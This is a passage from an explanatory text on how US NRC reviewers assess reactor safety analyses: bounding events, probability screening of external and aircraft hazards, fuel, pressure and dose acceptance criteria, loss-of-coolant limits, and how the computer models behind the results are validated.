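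The strength of such a claim depends on how similar the events are. Suppose two valves can each cut off the flow of steam, and one closes faster. With everything else equal, the faster valve may cause a higher peak pressure, and the reviewer can accept this comparison without a new calculation. But if closing the faster valve also triggered an earlier reactor shutdown, the slower valve could be worse.

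The staff have become a little more careful about comparing events. They called comparisons between AOOs of the same type "easily justified" in the NRC's 2007 version, but wrote in the 2023 draft that such a comparison "may be readily justified" in some cases. Both versions require closer scrutiny when an applicant compares an AOO of one type with a postulated accident of another. The draft's reason is that physical effects and plant systems can interact in complicated ways. For example, a large pipe break and a turbine trip strain the plant so differently that an engineer's intuition about which is worse isn't very reliable.

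Applicants can also make mistakes because the criteria differ between categories. An applicant might show that the core stays coolable after a coolant pump seizes, even though some cladding fails. That result can't cover a pump losing power, which is an AOO, because the fuel has to stay intact in an AOO. The applicant could use the seized pump as the bounding event only if the fuel met that stricter limit after the seizure too.

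Bounding claims also make many conclusions depend on a few calculations. If the applicant later finds an error in the limiting case, or a change to the plant makes a different event the limiting one, the applicant has to reconsider every event that the original case was supposed to cover. This is a reasonable trade-off for a shorter analysis, provided that the application records the basis for each comparison so that someone can find the affected claims. Reviewers are instructed to give "particular attention" to those bases.

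### Hazards from outside the plant

An explosion at a nearby factory, a cloud of toxic gas from a train, or an aircraft crash might also endanger a reactor. A reviewer can imagine a bad enough accident of this kind at almost any site, so the staff screen these hazards by probability. The applicant has to design the plant for the more likely ones and can set the rest aside.

The NRC's *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981), Section 2.2.3 of the SRP, sets a threshold of about one in ten million per year for design basis events. The threshold applies to the estimated rate of accidents that would expose the public to more radiation than the guideline doses in the NRC's siting rules. A chemical lorry might crash near the plant far more often than that without becoming a design basis event, as long as very few of the crashes could lead to such doses. The applicant must treat each type of accident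 above the threshold as a design basis event, analyse its effects on the plant's safety equipment, and take measures against them, such as stronger walls or fire protection.

The staff also accept an estimate of about one in a million per year if reasonable qualitative arguments show that the realistic figure is lower. Suppose an applicant estimated the risk from gas tankers on a nearby road at five in ten million, assuming that every tanker was full and that the wind always blew towards the plant. The reviewer could accept the estimate, because correcting either assumption would lower it. The NRC revised Section 2.2.3 in March 2007, and that edition was still current in November 2025. The SRP's 2010 section on aircraft cites Section 2.2.3 for both figures, so the NRC appears to have kept the test.

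A rate of one in ten million per year is too low to observe at a single plant, so analysts estimate it from things they can count, such as tanker crashes per mile, and from assumptions about what happens after a crash. The 1981 section includes a sensible check: if a simple extension of the applicant's model would predict an accident rate that has been observed, the analyst should compare the prediction with the record. For example, a model of explosions on barges passing the plant might also predict how many barges explode on the whole river. For hazards serious enough to affect approval of the site, NRC staff make their own probability calculation.

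These measures reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Grabaskas and colleagues tested a simplified probabilistic analysis of earthquakes for an advanced reactor design, using an approach that considers sequences as rare as five in ten million per year. The results depended mainly on the uncertainty about how often severe earthquakes happen, because events that rare lie beyond the historical data. The staff wrote in the 1981 section that it is hard to put accurate numbers on unprecedented hazards, so "judgment must be used" about the overall risk. Even with a numerical threshold, a reviewer of the rarest hazards is partly judging whether the applicant's assumptions are believable.

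Several small risks can also add up. The staff give the example of a site where accidents at a factory, on a railway, on a road and on passing ships each have a probability of about one in ten million per year of producing a damaging shock wave. A reviewer might accept any one of these risks alone, but their combined probability is about four in ten million per year, so the staff may decide that the plant needs extra protection. The NRC repeats this example in its guidance on early site permits, which approve a site before the company has chosen a reactor.

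### Working out the risk from aircraft

Aircraft have a section of their own, the NRC's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010), Section 3.5.1.6 of the SRP. The threshold is again about one in ten million per year for crashes that would exceed the guideline doses. To save work, a plant passes without any calculation if it is far enough from air traffic:

- For an airport 5 to 10 miles away, the number of take-offs and landings a year must be below 500 times the square of the distance in miles. Beyond 10 miles, the multiplier is 1,000.
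- The plant must be at least 5 miles from military training routes, and routes with more than 1,000 flights a year or with activities such as practice bombing need a closer look even then.
- The plant must be at least 2 miles beyond the edge of any federal airway, holding pattern or approach pattern.

An airport 6 miles away could therefore have up to 18,000 take-offs and landings a year, or about 49 a day. When TVA applied for an early site permit at Clinch River, NRC staff found five airports between 5 and 10 miles from the site. None had enough traffic to exceed the limit, so the staff didn't consider them a hazard.

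A site that fails one of these tests needs a detailed review. For a plant near an airway, the staff give this formula as one way to estimate the probability of a crash into the plant each year:

**P = C × N × A / w**

C is the chance that an aircraft crashes per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year along the airway, A is the effective area of the plant in square miles, and w is the width of the airway in miles. A includes the ground around the buildings where a crashing aircraft could skid. If the plant lies outside the airway, the analyst adds to w twice the distance from the plant to the airway's edge. For commercial aircraft, the staff have used a crash rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, or four crashes for every ten billion miles flown.

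The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 flights a year use an airway 8 miles wide, and that the plant is 1 mile outside it, so w is 10. Suppose also that the plant's effective area is 0.02 square miles. Multiplying the crash rate by the number of flights gives 4 × 10⁻⁵ crashes a year for each mile along the airway. Dividing by the width of 10 miles gives 4 × 10⁻⁶ per square mile, and multiplying by the effective area gives 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or one crash in 12.5 million years. This is below one in ten million (10⁻⁷), so the plant passes. If traffic doubled, the result would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and the plant would fail.

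A reviewer can redo the calculation in a minute, which is a strength, but most of the difficulty is in the inputs. The staff may want a more detailed analysis of the crash rate when an airway carries more than 100 flights a day, and the invented airway carries about 274. The reviewer also has to add the risks from all the airways, airports and military activity around the site. If a nearby airport added another 3 × 10⁻⁸, the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the original plant would fail as well.

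The threshold is also looser than it looks. The criterion is a probability "less than an order of magnitude of 10⁻⁷", and a strict reader could object that 8 × 10⁻⁸ is of that order. But the formula counts every crash into the plant, while the criterion covers only crashes that would release a lot of radiation. An applicant that missed the criterion could do a more realistic analysis, since the staff will accept a probability of about one in a million if rigorous work shows that the true probability could be lower. If that analysis also failed, the applicant would have to design the plant to survive the crash and the fire. The staff also note that the military has been willing to move training routes away from nuclear plants, which removes the hazard.

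Some of the data behind the method are old. For crashes near airports, the reviewer uses a table of crash rates by distance from the runway, and its airline figures come from a 1973 paper by Eisenhut. The airliner rate is zero from 5 to 8 miles out, then rises again between 8 and 10 miles, probably because the data included too few crashes to give a reliable rate at each distance.

In slides for the US Department of Energy titled *Update on Aircraft Impact Analysis Using FAA Radar Data*, Joseph (2020) argued that the SRP method rests on outdated flight data. Satellite navigation lets aircraft fly directly instead of keeping to airways, and many small aircraft never file a flight plan. An analyst who counted only the traffic on a nearby airway could therefore get N badly wrong, even while following the formula exactly. Joseph's remedy was to count flights from radar records.

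The probability test covers accidents, but deliberate attacks need different treatment because an attacker chooses the target. The NRC treats an aircraft impact as a beyond-design-basis event under a separate rule for new reactors.

### Looking for what is missing

A reviewer can check each entry on any list of accidents or hazards, but nothing in the application will point to an event that nobody thought of. Precise criteria can make this problem worse, because a long set of careful calculations makes the list look complete even when it isn't.

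NRC staff sensibly do their own search for hazards outside the plant. The NRC's *Identification of Potential Hazards in Site Vicinity* (2007), a text prepared for that year's revision of Sections 2.2.1 and 2.2.2, tells reviewers to cover every facility and activity within 5 miles, and more distant ones that could affect safety equipment. Reviewers compare the applicant's account with maps, aerial photographs, and information from government agencies and applications for other plants in the area. They also visit the site and talk to local officials. Some of the detail comes from past accidents. When a train derailed and exploded in Laurel, Mississippi, in 1969, investigators put the range of a "rocketing" tank car at 350 metres, so reviewers check whether a railway passes that close.

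After this search, the reviewer can state in the safety evaluation report that the staff have identified "all potentially hazardous activities" on the site and nearby. This claim is strong but fairly reasonable when the area is limited and much of the evidence comes from people other than the applicant.

The reviewer has much less information about what can go wrong inside a new plant, and the applicant supplies most of the information about the design. The reviewer can examine the search method, compare the events with the seven types and draw on the record of similar plants. In the 2023 draft, the NRC staff also note that the General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for plants like those already licensed when the criteria came out, and that advanced designs and unusual sites may need additional ones. Reviewers therefore know to be more suspicious of these designs and sites, but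 not which events may be missing. Decades of operation have already exposed many of the omissions for familiar reactors, so a missing event is more likely for a new reactor, and the reviewer has fewer ways to notice it.

A complete list can also go out of date. Reviewers consider future hazards over the plant's life when they have definite information about them, but an early site permit makes later corrections harder. When a company relies on the permit in a later application, the staff normally can't reopen the site characteristics they have accepted, unless there is a problem with compliance or adequate protection. The company must report relevant changes it knows about.

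At Clinch River, the staff knew that a general aviation airport, which would serve mostly small private aircraft, was likely to be built nearby. Planners were considering a site about 6 miles away. The NRC therefore required any later applicant using the permit to assess the crash risk from the airport, wherever it was built. If the airport stayed at 6 miles and had fewer than 18,000 take-offs and landings a year, it would pass without a calculation. For a busier airport, the applicant would need a crash rate, but the SRP's table has no general aviation data beyond 5 miles from the runway. The applicant would have to find the data elsewhere, perhaps in work like *Updated General Aviation Non-Airport Crash Density Values* (Walker, 2026), which uses US accident records from 2000 to 2019.

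## What results count as acceptable

The 2007 version of Section 15.0 explains this in terms of risk. If risk means the frequency of an event multiplied by its consequences, all AOOs and postulated accidents should produce "about the same level of risk". An accident a thousand times rarer than another could then do a thousand times as much harm. The 2023 draft leaves out the multiplication and adds that the level of risk must be "acceptably low". The addition is an improvement, because a plant could have the same risk from every event and still be dangerous.

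The dose limits don't closely follow the multiplication of frequency by consequence. The average American receives a radiation dose of about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, including medical scans. The NRC's rules let a plant give a member of the public at most 0.1 rem a year in normal operation, while the limit for the worst postulated accidents is 25 rem. If an anticipated operational occurrence (AOO) gave a dose of 0.1 rem every year, and an accident gave 25 rem once in 10,000 years, the accident would add an average of 0.0025 rem a year, a fortieth as much as the AOO. With these invented frequencies, the accident limit is much stricter than equal risk would require. That seems sensible, because engineers know the frequencies of rare accidents least well.

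### Criteria for AOOs and postulated accidents

The 2023 draft has a table of the basic criteria, which comes to this in plainer words:

| What the reviewer checks | AOO | Postulated accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Stays within the specified acceptable fuel design limits | Damage is small enough to meet the dose limits, the plant reaches a safe and stable condition, and water can still cool the core |
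| Highest pressure in the coolant and main steam systems | Service Level B | Service Level C |
| Radioactive release | Ordinary radiation limits in 10 CFR Part 20 | Up to 25 rem for the worst accidents, less for likelier ones |
| Escalation | Doesn't become a postulated accident without a separate fault, and doesn't disable the coolant system or containment as a barrier | Doesn't disable the systems that the analysis relies on to deal with it |

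The service levels come from the pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

In 2007, the staff wrote the criteria as two lists and included more of the numbers. For an AOO, pressure had to stay below 110% of the design value, and the fuel had to pass the 95/95 statistical test. The staff set no separate limit on radioactive release in an AOO, presumably because intact fuel releases little. For a postulated accident, they required only that pressure stay below "acceptable design limits". The draft is more definite about pressure in accidents, but readers have to look elsewhere for the AOO fuel limits.

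The rule against escalation is needed because postulated accidents are allowed looser limits on the assumption that they are rare. If an AOO could cause a postulated accident by itself, the accident would happen as often as the AOO. For example, many pressurized-water reactors control their pressure with a tank partly full of steam. If the emergency pumps start by mistake, they can fill this tank and force water through relief valves designed for steam. A valve might then stick open and drain the reactor. An applicant couldn't call the stuck valve a separate fault, because the AOO caused it.

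For older plants that still use more event categories, the criteria include an intermediate level of damage. In an incident that might happen once in the plant's life, a small fraction of the fuel is allowed to fail, even if repairs keep the plant shut for a long time. At a pressurized-water reactor, the release may exceed the ordinary Part 20 limits, but it must not restrict public use of the land beyond the exclusion radius. For new plants, the staff classify such incidents as anticipated operational occurrences (AOOs), so a new reactor must keep its fuel intact in some events that could damage fuel at an older one.

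A reactor must also keep meeting the limits over time. Under the NRC staff's 2023 draft, reactors that rely on passive safety systems, which work by means such as gravity and natural circulation, must reach a safe and stable condition. They must stay there for at least 72 hours without help from operators or from power supplies that aren't safety-related. The site also needs enough equipment and supplies to last seven days. Beyond 72 hours, the reviewer looks for worsening trends, such as a temperature that is still below its limit but slowly rising.

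### Overheated fuel rods

When a film of steam covers a fuel rod, the cladding can heat up by hundreds of degrees within seconds. Engineers call the start of this process departure from nucleate boiling. They check for it using the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), which is the critical heat flow divided by the calculated heat flow.

A DNBR just above 1 would be enough if engineers could predict the critical heat flow exactly. They estimate it by heating bundles of electric rods in a test loop, recording when the steam film forms, and fitting an equation to the results. Individual results fall somewhat above or below the equation's predictions. Under the 95/95 criterion, there must be a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids the steam film. The probability requirement allows for this scatter, and the confidence requirement allows for the limited number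 of tests.

If the scatter follows a normal distribution and the equation is right on average, the limit is:

**DNBR limit = 1 / (1 − k × s)**

Here s is the standard deviation of the test results as a fraction of the predicted value, and k is a statistical factor that depends on the number of tests. Suppose a fuel supplier runs 100 tests, for which k is 1.93, and finds a standard deviation of 9%. The limit is then 1 / (1 − 0.174), or 1.21, so the predicted critical heat flow must be at least 21% higher than the heat flow in the rod. With an unlimited number of tests, k would fall to 1.645 and the limit to 1.17. Suppliers have a good incentive to run more tests because doing so can lower the limit. For boiling-water reactors, engineers use a similar measure called the critical power ratio.

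If the hottest rod falls below the limit in an AOO, the criterion isn't met, and the applicant has to change the design or how the plant operates. For postulated accidents, the 2007 version instead has the analyst assume that any rod below the limit has failed. If 2,000 of the 50,000 rods in a large core fell below it, the analyst would count 4% of the rods as failed and include their radioactive gas in the dose calculation. Some of those rods would probably survive a brief period under steam, so the assumption tends to overstate the damage.

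Besides guarding against overheating and melting, the fuel design limits restrict how far the cladding may stretch. When the power rises quickly, the pellet expands and pushes outwards on the cladding, which can damage it.

### Too much pressure

Engineers design the coolant system of a typical pressurized-water reactor for about 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi), or 170 times atmospheric pressure. Under the 110% criterion, the pressure could reach 2,750 psi in an AOO. The Service Level B limit is usually the same, and the equipment should need no repairs afterwards. Service Level C allows some parts to deform permanently as long as they still hold the coolant in. The owner may have to inspect or repair those parts before restarting the plant.

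A reviewer has to consider how brittle the vessel is as well as its peak pressure. In the 2007 version, the NRC staff also mention brittle failure, in which steel cracks suddenly instead of stretching first. Steel is more brittle when it is cold, and years of neutron bombardment make the vessel more brittle still. The reactor cools quickly when a steam pipe breaks, so a pressure that would be harmless in a hot vessel might then be dangerous.

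### Five limits for a loss of coolant

When a pipe breaks and water escapes, the emergency cooling system has to replace it before the fuel gets too hot. For this accident, the applicant must meet the criteria above and five more from 10 CFR 50.46:

1. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C) anywhere.
2. Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the original cladding thickness at any point.
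3. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
5. After the emergency system has started successfully, it must keep the core temperature "acceptably low" and go on removing heat for as long as the radioactive material requires.

The temperature and oxidation limits together guard against brittle cladding. Cladding normally runs at around 350°C. At much higher temperatures, its zirconium takes oxygen from the steam, which makes the metal brittle. When emergency water reaches a brittle rod, the sudden cooling can shatter it and drop fuel pellets into the gaps where water should flow. Typical cladding is a little under 0.6 millimetres thick, so the 17% oxidation limit is equivalent to about a tenth of a millimetre. The temperature limit is also needed because at very high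 temperatures the oxygen spreads further into the remaining metal and can make it brittle sooner.

The reaction also gives off heat and speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so some engineers describe 2,200°F as a guard against a runaway reaction. Ralph Meyer disputed this explanation in a 2022 petition, which the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) summarises. Meyer also rejected the idea that cladding becomes brittle because it gets thinner. The limit has stayed in force for decades even though not everyone who uses it agrees on why it works.

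The hydrogen limit protects the containment, where the gas could burn or explode. A core with 20 tonnes of zirconium in its cladding would produce about 880 kilograms of hydrogen if all of it reacted with steam, so the limit, 1 percent of that, would be about 9 kilograms. This limit covers the whole core, while the oxidation limit applies to the worst spot. A few badly oxidised rods could therefore exceed the oxidation limit while total hydrogen stayed very low.

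The last two criteria, that the core stays coolable and that cooling continues over the long term, have no numerical limits. Fuel rods swell when they get hot and the pressure outside them drops, and if many swell at the same height, they can block the flow of water. How much blockage is too much depends on the fuel and the flow. A day after shutdown, a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 15 megawatts, so it still needs cooling. The pumps eventually have to reuse water that has collected on the containment floor, and pieces of pipe insulation might clog the screens in front of them. An analysis that stopped once the peak temperature had passed would miss this risk.

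### Dose limits outside the plant

The applicant also has to calculate two radiation doses to people nearby. The first is for a person at the boundary of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the company controls, during whichever two hours give the highest dose. The second is for a person at the outer edge of the low population zone, a larger area with few residents, during the whole release. Both are expressed as total effective dose equivalent, which combines the dose from radiation outside the body with the dose from inhaled material.

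The limit at both places is 25 rem for the worst accidents, five times the annual limit for a radiation worker. The regulation describes the 25 rem figure as a reference value for evaluating designs, not an acceptable dose to the public in an emergency.

For new reactors, the staff use the NRC's *Design Basis Accident Radiological Consequence Analyses for Advanced Light Water Reactors*, Section 15.0.3 of the SRP, which sets the limits for likelier accidents as fractions of the full value. A quarter of 25 rem is about 6.3 rem, and a tenth is 2.5 rem. The NRC also publishes these limits in Regulatory Guide 1.183. The July 2026 draft of its next revision, the NRC's *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design-Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026), has these values:

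| Accident | Dose limit |
|---|---|
| Loss of coolant, assuming that much of the core melts | 25 rem |
| Steam line break or steam generator tube rupture, with damaged fuel or unusually high iodine in the coolant beforehand | 25 rem |
| The same accidents with normal iodine beforehand | 2.5 rem |
| Control rod ejection (pressurized-water) or control rod drop (boiling-water) | 6.3 rem |
| Fuel handling accident | 6.3 rem |
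| Seized coolant pump (pressurized-water) | 2.5 rem |
| Loss of coolant in which fuel fragments escape from burst rods | 6.3 rem |

A broken steam line has two dose limits because the dose depends on how much radioactive iodine is in the coolant when the line breaks. The iodine comes from a few fuel rods, which usually leak slightly. The line is unlikely to break while the iodine level is unusually high, so the staff allow a larger dose for that combination. They are applying the idea of level risk to two versions of the same accident.

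The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, could change some of the rows. It would stop requiring every applicant to evaluate control rod ejection and drop accidents, and would let an applicant propose a different accident to test the systems that control the chain reaction.

Operators also need protection, because they have to stay in the control room and manage the accident. Their dose limit has been 5 rem. The NRC's draft guide and proposed rule would let a plant use 10 rem without further justification. For a loss-of-coolant accident with a melted core, a plant could use up to 25 rem if its risk assessment estimated core damage at no more than once in 100,000 years. This follows the logic of the other criteria by allowing a higher dose where the accident is less likely. However, the limit would then depend on a risk estimate,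 which is harder to check than a fixed number.

### The same dose can pass or fail

Suppose an applicant's analysis of a loss-of-coolant accident gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,950°F, a maximum oxidation of 8%, a hydrogen total of 0.3% and a highest dose outside the plant of 12 rem. The temperature is 250°F below its limit, and each of the other results is less than half its limit, so the analysis passes every numerical test.

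The applicant gets these results from two calculations, each for a different accident. For the temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, the applicant assumes that the emergency cooling works, apart from the worst single failure. At 1,950°F the core is damaged at most in places and is far from melting, so a dose of 12 rem would be surprisingly high. For the dose, the NRC staff have the applicant assume that much of the core melts, even though the safety equipment should prevent it. This tests the containment and the systems that reduce the release. The applicant also assumes that the containment stays intact and leaks only at its design rate, so the 12 rem can't be used to estimate the dose if the containment broke open.

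The reviewer still has to decide whether the applicant has shown that the swollen fuel rods leave enough room for water and that cooling will continue for as long as the plant needs it. The reviewer also judges whether the applicant tried enough break sizes and locations. A large break might produce the highest temperature for a minute, while a smaller one oxidises the cladding more because the cladding stays almost as hot for much longer. For the dose, the reviewer checks the assumptions about leaks and weather, and whether the applicant found the two hours with the highest dose, which may not be the first two. All of this also depends on whether the computer model is good enough.

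Now suppose the 12 rem comes from a fuel handling accident, in which a crane drops a used fuel assembly under water and some of its rods break. The limit for this accident is 6.3 rem, so the analysis fails, even though a person at the boundary would receive the same dose as in the first case. The limit is lower because workers move fuel at every refuelling, which makes a dropped assembly more likely than a core melt.

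The applicant could add filters, seal the building faster, or wait longer before moving the fuel. If nearly all the dose came from iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, waiting another eight days would cut the dose to about 6 rem and the analysis would pass. The regulator can leave the choice to the applicant, which would probably compare the cost of a longer refuelling with the price of better filters.

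Twelve rem would also exceed the limit in the last row of the draft table. Unlike the calculation with the melted core, the calculation for that row assumes a loss of coolant in which the emergency cooling works, and it adds the radioactive material from fuel that has spilled out of burst rods. If an applicant reported only "the dose from a loss of coolant," the reviewer couldn't tell which limit applied.

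### How an application presents its results

The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a large pressurized-water reactor that the French company Areva wanted to sell in the United States. Twenty-three sections of its accident chapter have a subsection called "SRP Acceptance Criteria". The section on a turbine trip covers the cause, method, results, radiological consequences and conclusions, then compares the analysis with the SRP. This comparison takes up roughly half of the section's five pages.

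Areva organised the loss-of-coolant section differently, and its four parts follow the 50.46 criteria fairly closely:

| Part of the loss-of-coolant section | Approximate length | Criteria it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Large breaks | 7 pages | Temperature, oxidation and hydrogen |
| Small breaks | 11 pages | Temperature, oxidation and hydrogen |
| Coolable core geometry | 2 pages | A shape that water can cool |
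| Long-term core cooling | 4 pages | Continued removal of heat |

The radiological analysis of a loss-of-coolant accident comes much earlier in the chapter, with the dose calculations for other accidents. A reviewer who turned straight to the loss-of-coolant section would find how hot the fuel gets but not the dose to the public. This arrangement is reasonable because the two calculations use different assumptions, but it could easily confuse an outside reader.

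Areva's section on a turbine losing its electrical load gives a method and conclusions, but no results or comparison with the SRP. This is probably because the turbine trip in the next section covers the same effects.

### Why most limits are stand-ins

The NRC wants to prevent harm to people, but most of its acceptance criteria set limits on the reactor's metal and water. An analyst predicting illness from an overheated fuel rod would need to know how much radioactive material leaves the rod, how much settles inside the containment, how much leaks out, which way the wind is blowing, who lives nearby and whether they leave in time. Every step adds uncertainty. The dose models alone have a few dozen to several hundred inputs, according to the NRC's draft guide, and analysts usually report the result as a single number without a range.

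It is better to stop the calculation at the earliest point that shows whether the result is acceptable. In an anticipated operational occurrence (AOO), that point is usually the cladding, because if the fuel rods stay intact, the reviewer doesn't need to know how wind would spread a release. In a postulated accident some rods may fail, so the calculation has to continue to the site boundary. Even then, the applicant calculates the dose to a hypothetical person there, so the result doesn't depend on how many people live nearby.

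The accidents are partly stand-ins too. In the draft guide, the staff call them "surrogates" for testing safety equipment and say they were never meant to represent actual sequences of events. No one expects a core to melt while all the cooling equipment works, but a containment that can cope with that accident can probably cope with many real ones that nobody has analysed.

Stand-ins only protect people if the limits leave some margin before real harm begins. Zirconium cladding melts at around 1,850°C, more than 600°C above the regulatory limit, so a small error in the temperature wouldn't be the difference between a safe core and a molten one. The calculation itself usually adds more margin. In a 1988 rule, the NRC reported that real cladding temperatures in a loss-of-coolant accident would be "much lower" than the prescribed methods predicted. The NRC staff have sometimes tightened a limit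 as well. In a 1996 draft of the SRP's loss-of-coolant section, they used 20 rem to the whole body for construction permits, instead of the usual 25, in case the weather data or the design changed later.

The gap between a result and its limit is margin too, but the company can use it up. If its analysis gives a peak temperature of 1,950°F, it might raise the reactor's power and accept 2,100°F. The plant would still meet the 2,200°F limit but have less protection against a mistake in the analysis, so the company may need the NRC's approval before making a change that reduces the safety margin. A result of 2,199°F passes and one of 2,201°F fails, even though no instrument could detect the difference between the two rods. When a dose result is close to its limit, the NRC staff suggest that the company vary the uncertain inputs to see how easily the result changes.

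A stand-in may also stop working when the technology changes. Section 50.46 covers uranium oxide pellets in cylindrical Zircaloy cladding, as the NRC noted in a response to petitions about the temperature limit. A limit that prevents brittleness in one metal may be too high or too low for another, whereas a dose of 25 rem does the same harm whatever the cladding is made of. Research has since found more ways that even zirconium cladding can become brittle, which led to the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014).

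Meyer's main objection was that the temperature and oxidation limits restrict the wrong quantities. Fuel that has been in the reactor for a long time can crumble, and if a rod bursts, the fragments may spill into the coolant even if the cladding stays below 2,200°F. Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace both limits with a cap on burst rods of 1% of the core for a small pipe break and 10% for a large one, as in Germany. The cap would be closer to the actual concern, and a reviewer could understand it without knowing much about zirconium. Meyer acknowledged that the percentages came from engineering judgment and wanted more research to support them.

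Two fuel suppliers and two industry groups opposed the petition, and the NRC denied it in July 2025. The agency said it preferred an approach that took account of risk and performance. It also had reasonable assurance that, at the levels of fuel use it then allowed, spilled fuel would not prevent core cooling on a large scale. A year later, while preparing for fuel that stays in the reactor longer, the staff added the 6.3 rem limit for escaped fragments to the draft guide. They chose to limit the dose from spilled fuel rather than the number of rods that burst. A dose limit is closer to the harm that matters, but the applicant has to estimate how much fuel escapes and where it goes before the reviewer can apply it.

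## What makes the calculation acceptable

Nobody can break a large pipe in a working reactor to see how hot the fuel gets. A peak cladding temperature of 1,950°F is therefore a prediction from a computer program, and another program might predict 2,300°F for the same plant. So comparing the prediction with a limit means little until someone has checked the method that produced it.

The criteria for methods are in SRP Section 15.0.2, which the NRC first issued in December 2005 together with Regulatory Guide 1.203. *Regulatory Guide* (2006), the NRC notice announcing both, explained that the guide was for engineers developing a method and the SRP section was for the people reviewing it. Methods the NRC had already approved stayed acceptable. The NRC's index lists a March 2007 version of Section 15.0.2 as the latest.

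The guide has 20 steps in four stages. Engineers decide what the model has to predict, choose the experiments they will test it against, build it, and judge whether it is good enough. Choosing the experiments before building the model makes it harder to pick only the tests that the model passes.

### The documents and the model

The company has to submit a description of the accident, a theory manual, a user manual, comparisons with experiments, a sample uncertainty estimate and a quality assurance plan. A qualified engineer should be able to understand these documents without asking the person who wrote them.

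The user manual matters because two engineers can get different answers from the same program if, for example, they divide the reactor into different numbers of cells or switch on different options. Reviewers check that if someone leaves out a required input or enters an unacceptable value, either the program stops with an error message or an independent checker would catch the mistake.

For the same reason, the staff review the whole "evaluation model", which includes the programs, the assumptions, the procedure for choosing inputs, and any part of the calculation that engineers do outside the programs.

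The programs contain two kinds of equation. Field equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, so they apply very widely, but they have more unknowns than equations. Engineers fill the gap with closure relationships, many of which they have fitted to experiments. A simple one is Newton's law of cooling:

**q = h × (T₁ − T₂)**

In this equation, q is the heat flowing from each unit of surface area, T₁ is the temperature of the surface, T₂ is the temperature of the fluid, and h is a number that engineers usually get from experiments. The law leaves out the heat that a surface radiates, which is minor at 300°C but substantial at 1,000°C. A program that relied on this law alone would underestimate the heat lost by very hot fuel, even if its field equations were correct. The reviewer therefore checks that each closure relationship is valid over the full range of conditions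 in the accident.

The model also has to be detailed enough for the question. If it treats the flow as one-dimensional, it can't show hot water lying on top of cold water in a horizontal pipe.

### Ranking the physics

A pipe break involves dozens of physical processes, and no company can model and test them all equally well. Engineers usually set priorities with a phenomena identification and ranking table. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Topical Report NAT-9394*, a 2025 review of a method from the reactor company TerraPower, describes how to make one. Experts divide the accident into periods according to which processes dominate. For each period, they list the processes in each part of the plant and rank them by their effect on the result that matters, such as the peak cladding temperature.

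A highly ranked process needs an accurate model and thorough testing, while a rough model is enough for a low-ranked one. If the experts rank an important process too low, the company may never run the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

The NRC staff dealt with this well in the draft *Safety Evaluation Report* they released for the ACRS on NuScale's loss-of-coolant model. NuScale first made its table of ranked processes in 2008, revised it in 2013 and 2015, and reassessed it in 2022 for a more powerful version of its reactor. NuScale's report to the NRC included only the processes that its experts had ranked as highly important. The reviewers also read the underlying tables, which included the processes ranked medium, low or inactive. Any process that the experts had underrated would be among these.

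The ranking is still partly a matter of opinion. The staff acknowledge in Section 15.0.2 that its early stages can be subjective, and they want companies to revise it as they get more results. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticises the guide's process for leaving such judgments implicit, which makes it less transparent. That criticism seems fair, although a written ranking at least gives a reviewer something specific to dispute.

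### Testing the model against experiments

The company has to compare its model with two kinds of experiment. A separate effects test isolates one process, such as boiling around a bundle of electrically heated rods. An integral effects test uses a scale model of the plant to see how the processes interact. The company must freeze the model before these comparisons, because even a small change can affect the results in unexpected ways. It must also use the same program options as in the plant calculation, so that it can't adjust them to fit each test.

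A scale model never behaves exactly like the plant. If engineers halve every length, the wall area falls to a quarter and the volume to an eighth, so the model has twice as much wall for each litre of water and loses heat faster. The company has to identify these distortions and include them in its estimate of the uncertainty. Data from real plants don't have this problem, but plants usually have too few instruments to test individual parts of the calculation, so the staff mostly treat these data as supporting evidence.

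A model can also predict the right temperature by accident. In one case the staff cite, a program predicted the peak cladding temperature well as water refilled the core but got the proportion of steam in the core wrong. Another error must have roughly cancelled the first, and the two might not cancel in a full-sized reactor. Reviewers therefore look at all the important measurements and can accept a model only if it gets "the right answer for the right reasons".

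For the mPower reactor, the NRC required new tests only where existing knowledge and data were insufficient. That was reasonable because mPower was a light-water design, and engineers had been running experiments on such designs for decades.

Existing data may not match a new accident, though. To test a new equation for the critical heat flow in its fuel, NuScale split its data into three groups, fitted the equation to two and checked it against the third, rotating the groups. The three resulting safety limits were within 0.01 of each other. But the experiments used steady conditions, whereas the pressure would drop very quickly if one of the reactor's valves opened by mistake. Reviewers of an older program had found that steady-state data gave "mixed results" for such rapid drops. Some equations predicted the film of steam too late, or not at all.

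The NRC staff focused on this weakness, and NuScale's further explanation satisfied them. The explanation is proprietary, so the NRC removed it from the public version of the evaluation. Outsiders can see what the problem was and that the staff considered it solved, but they can't check the solution.

### Uncertainty and quality assurance

The company then has to estimate how far off the calculation could be. Errors can come from the equations, the measurements, the scaling, the way the user divided up the plant, and the plant's condition when the accident starts. Under Section 15.0.2, the combined uncertainty must be smaller than the margin between the result and its limit.

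The quality assurance plan covers how the company controls changes to the program, tests them and corrects errors. Reviewers also confirm that independent experts examined the model at key steps in its development. The NRC can audit the company's work directly. In February 2024, it inspected NuScale's procedures for controlling designs and developing programs.

### Assumptions that make the result worse

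Only realistic loss-of-coolant calculations require a full uncertainty analysis. For most other events, the analyst chooses assumptions that move the result closer to the limit.

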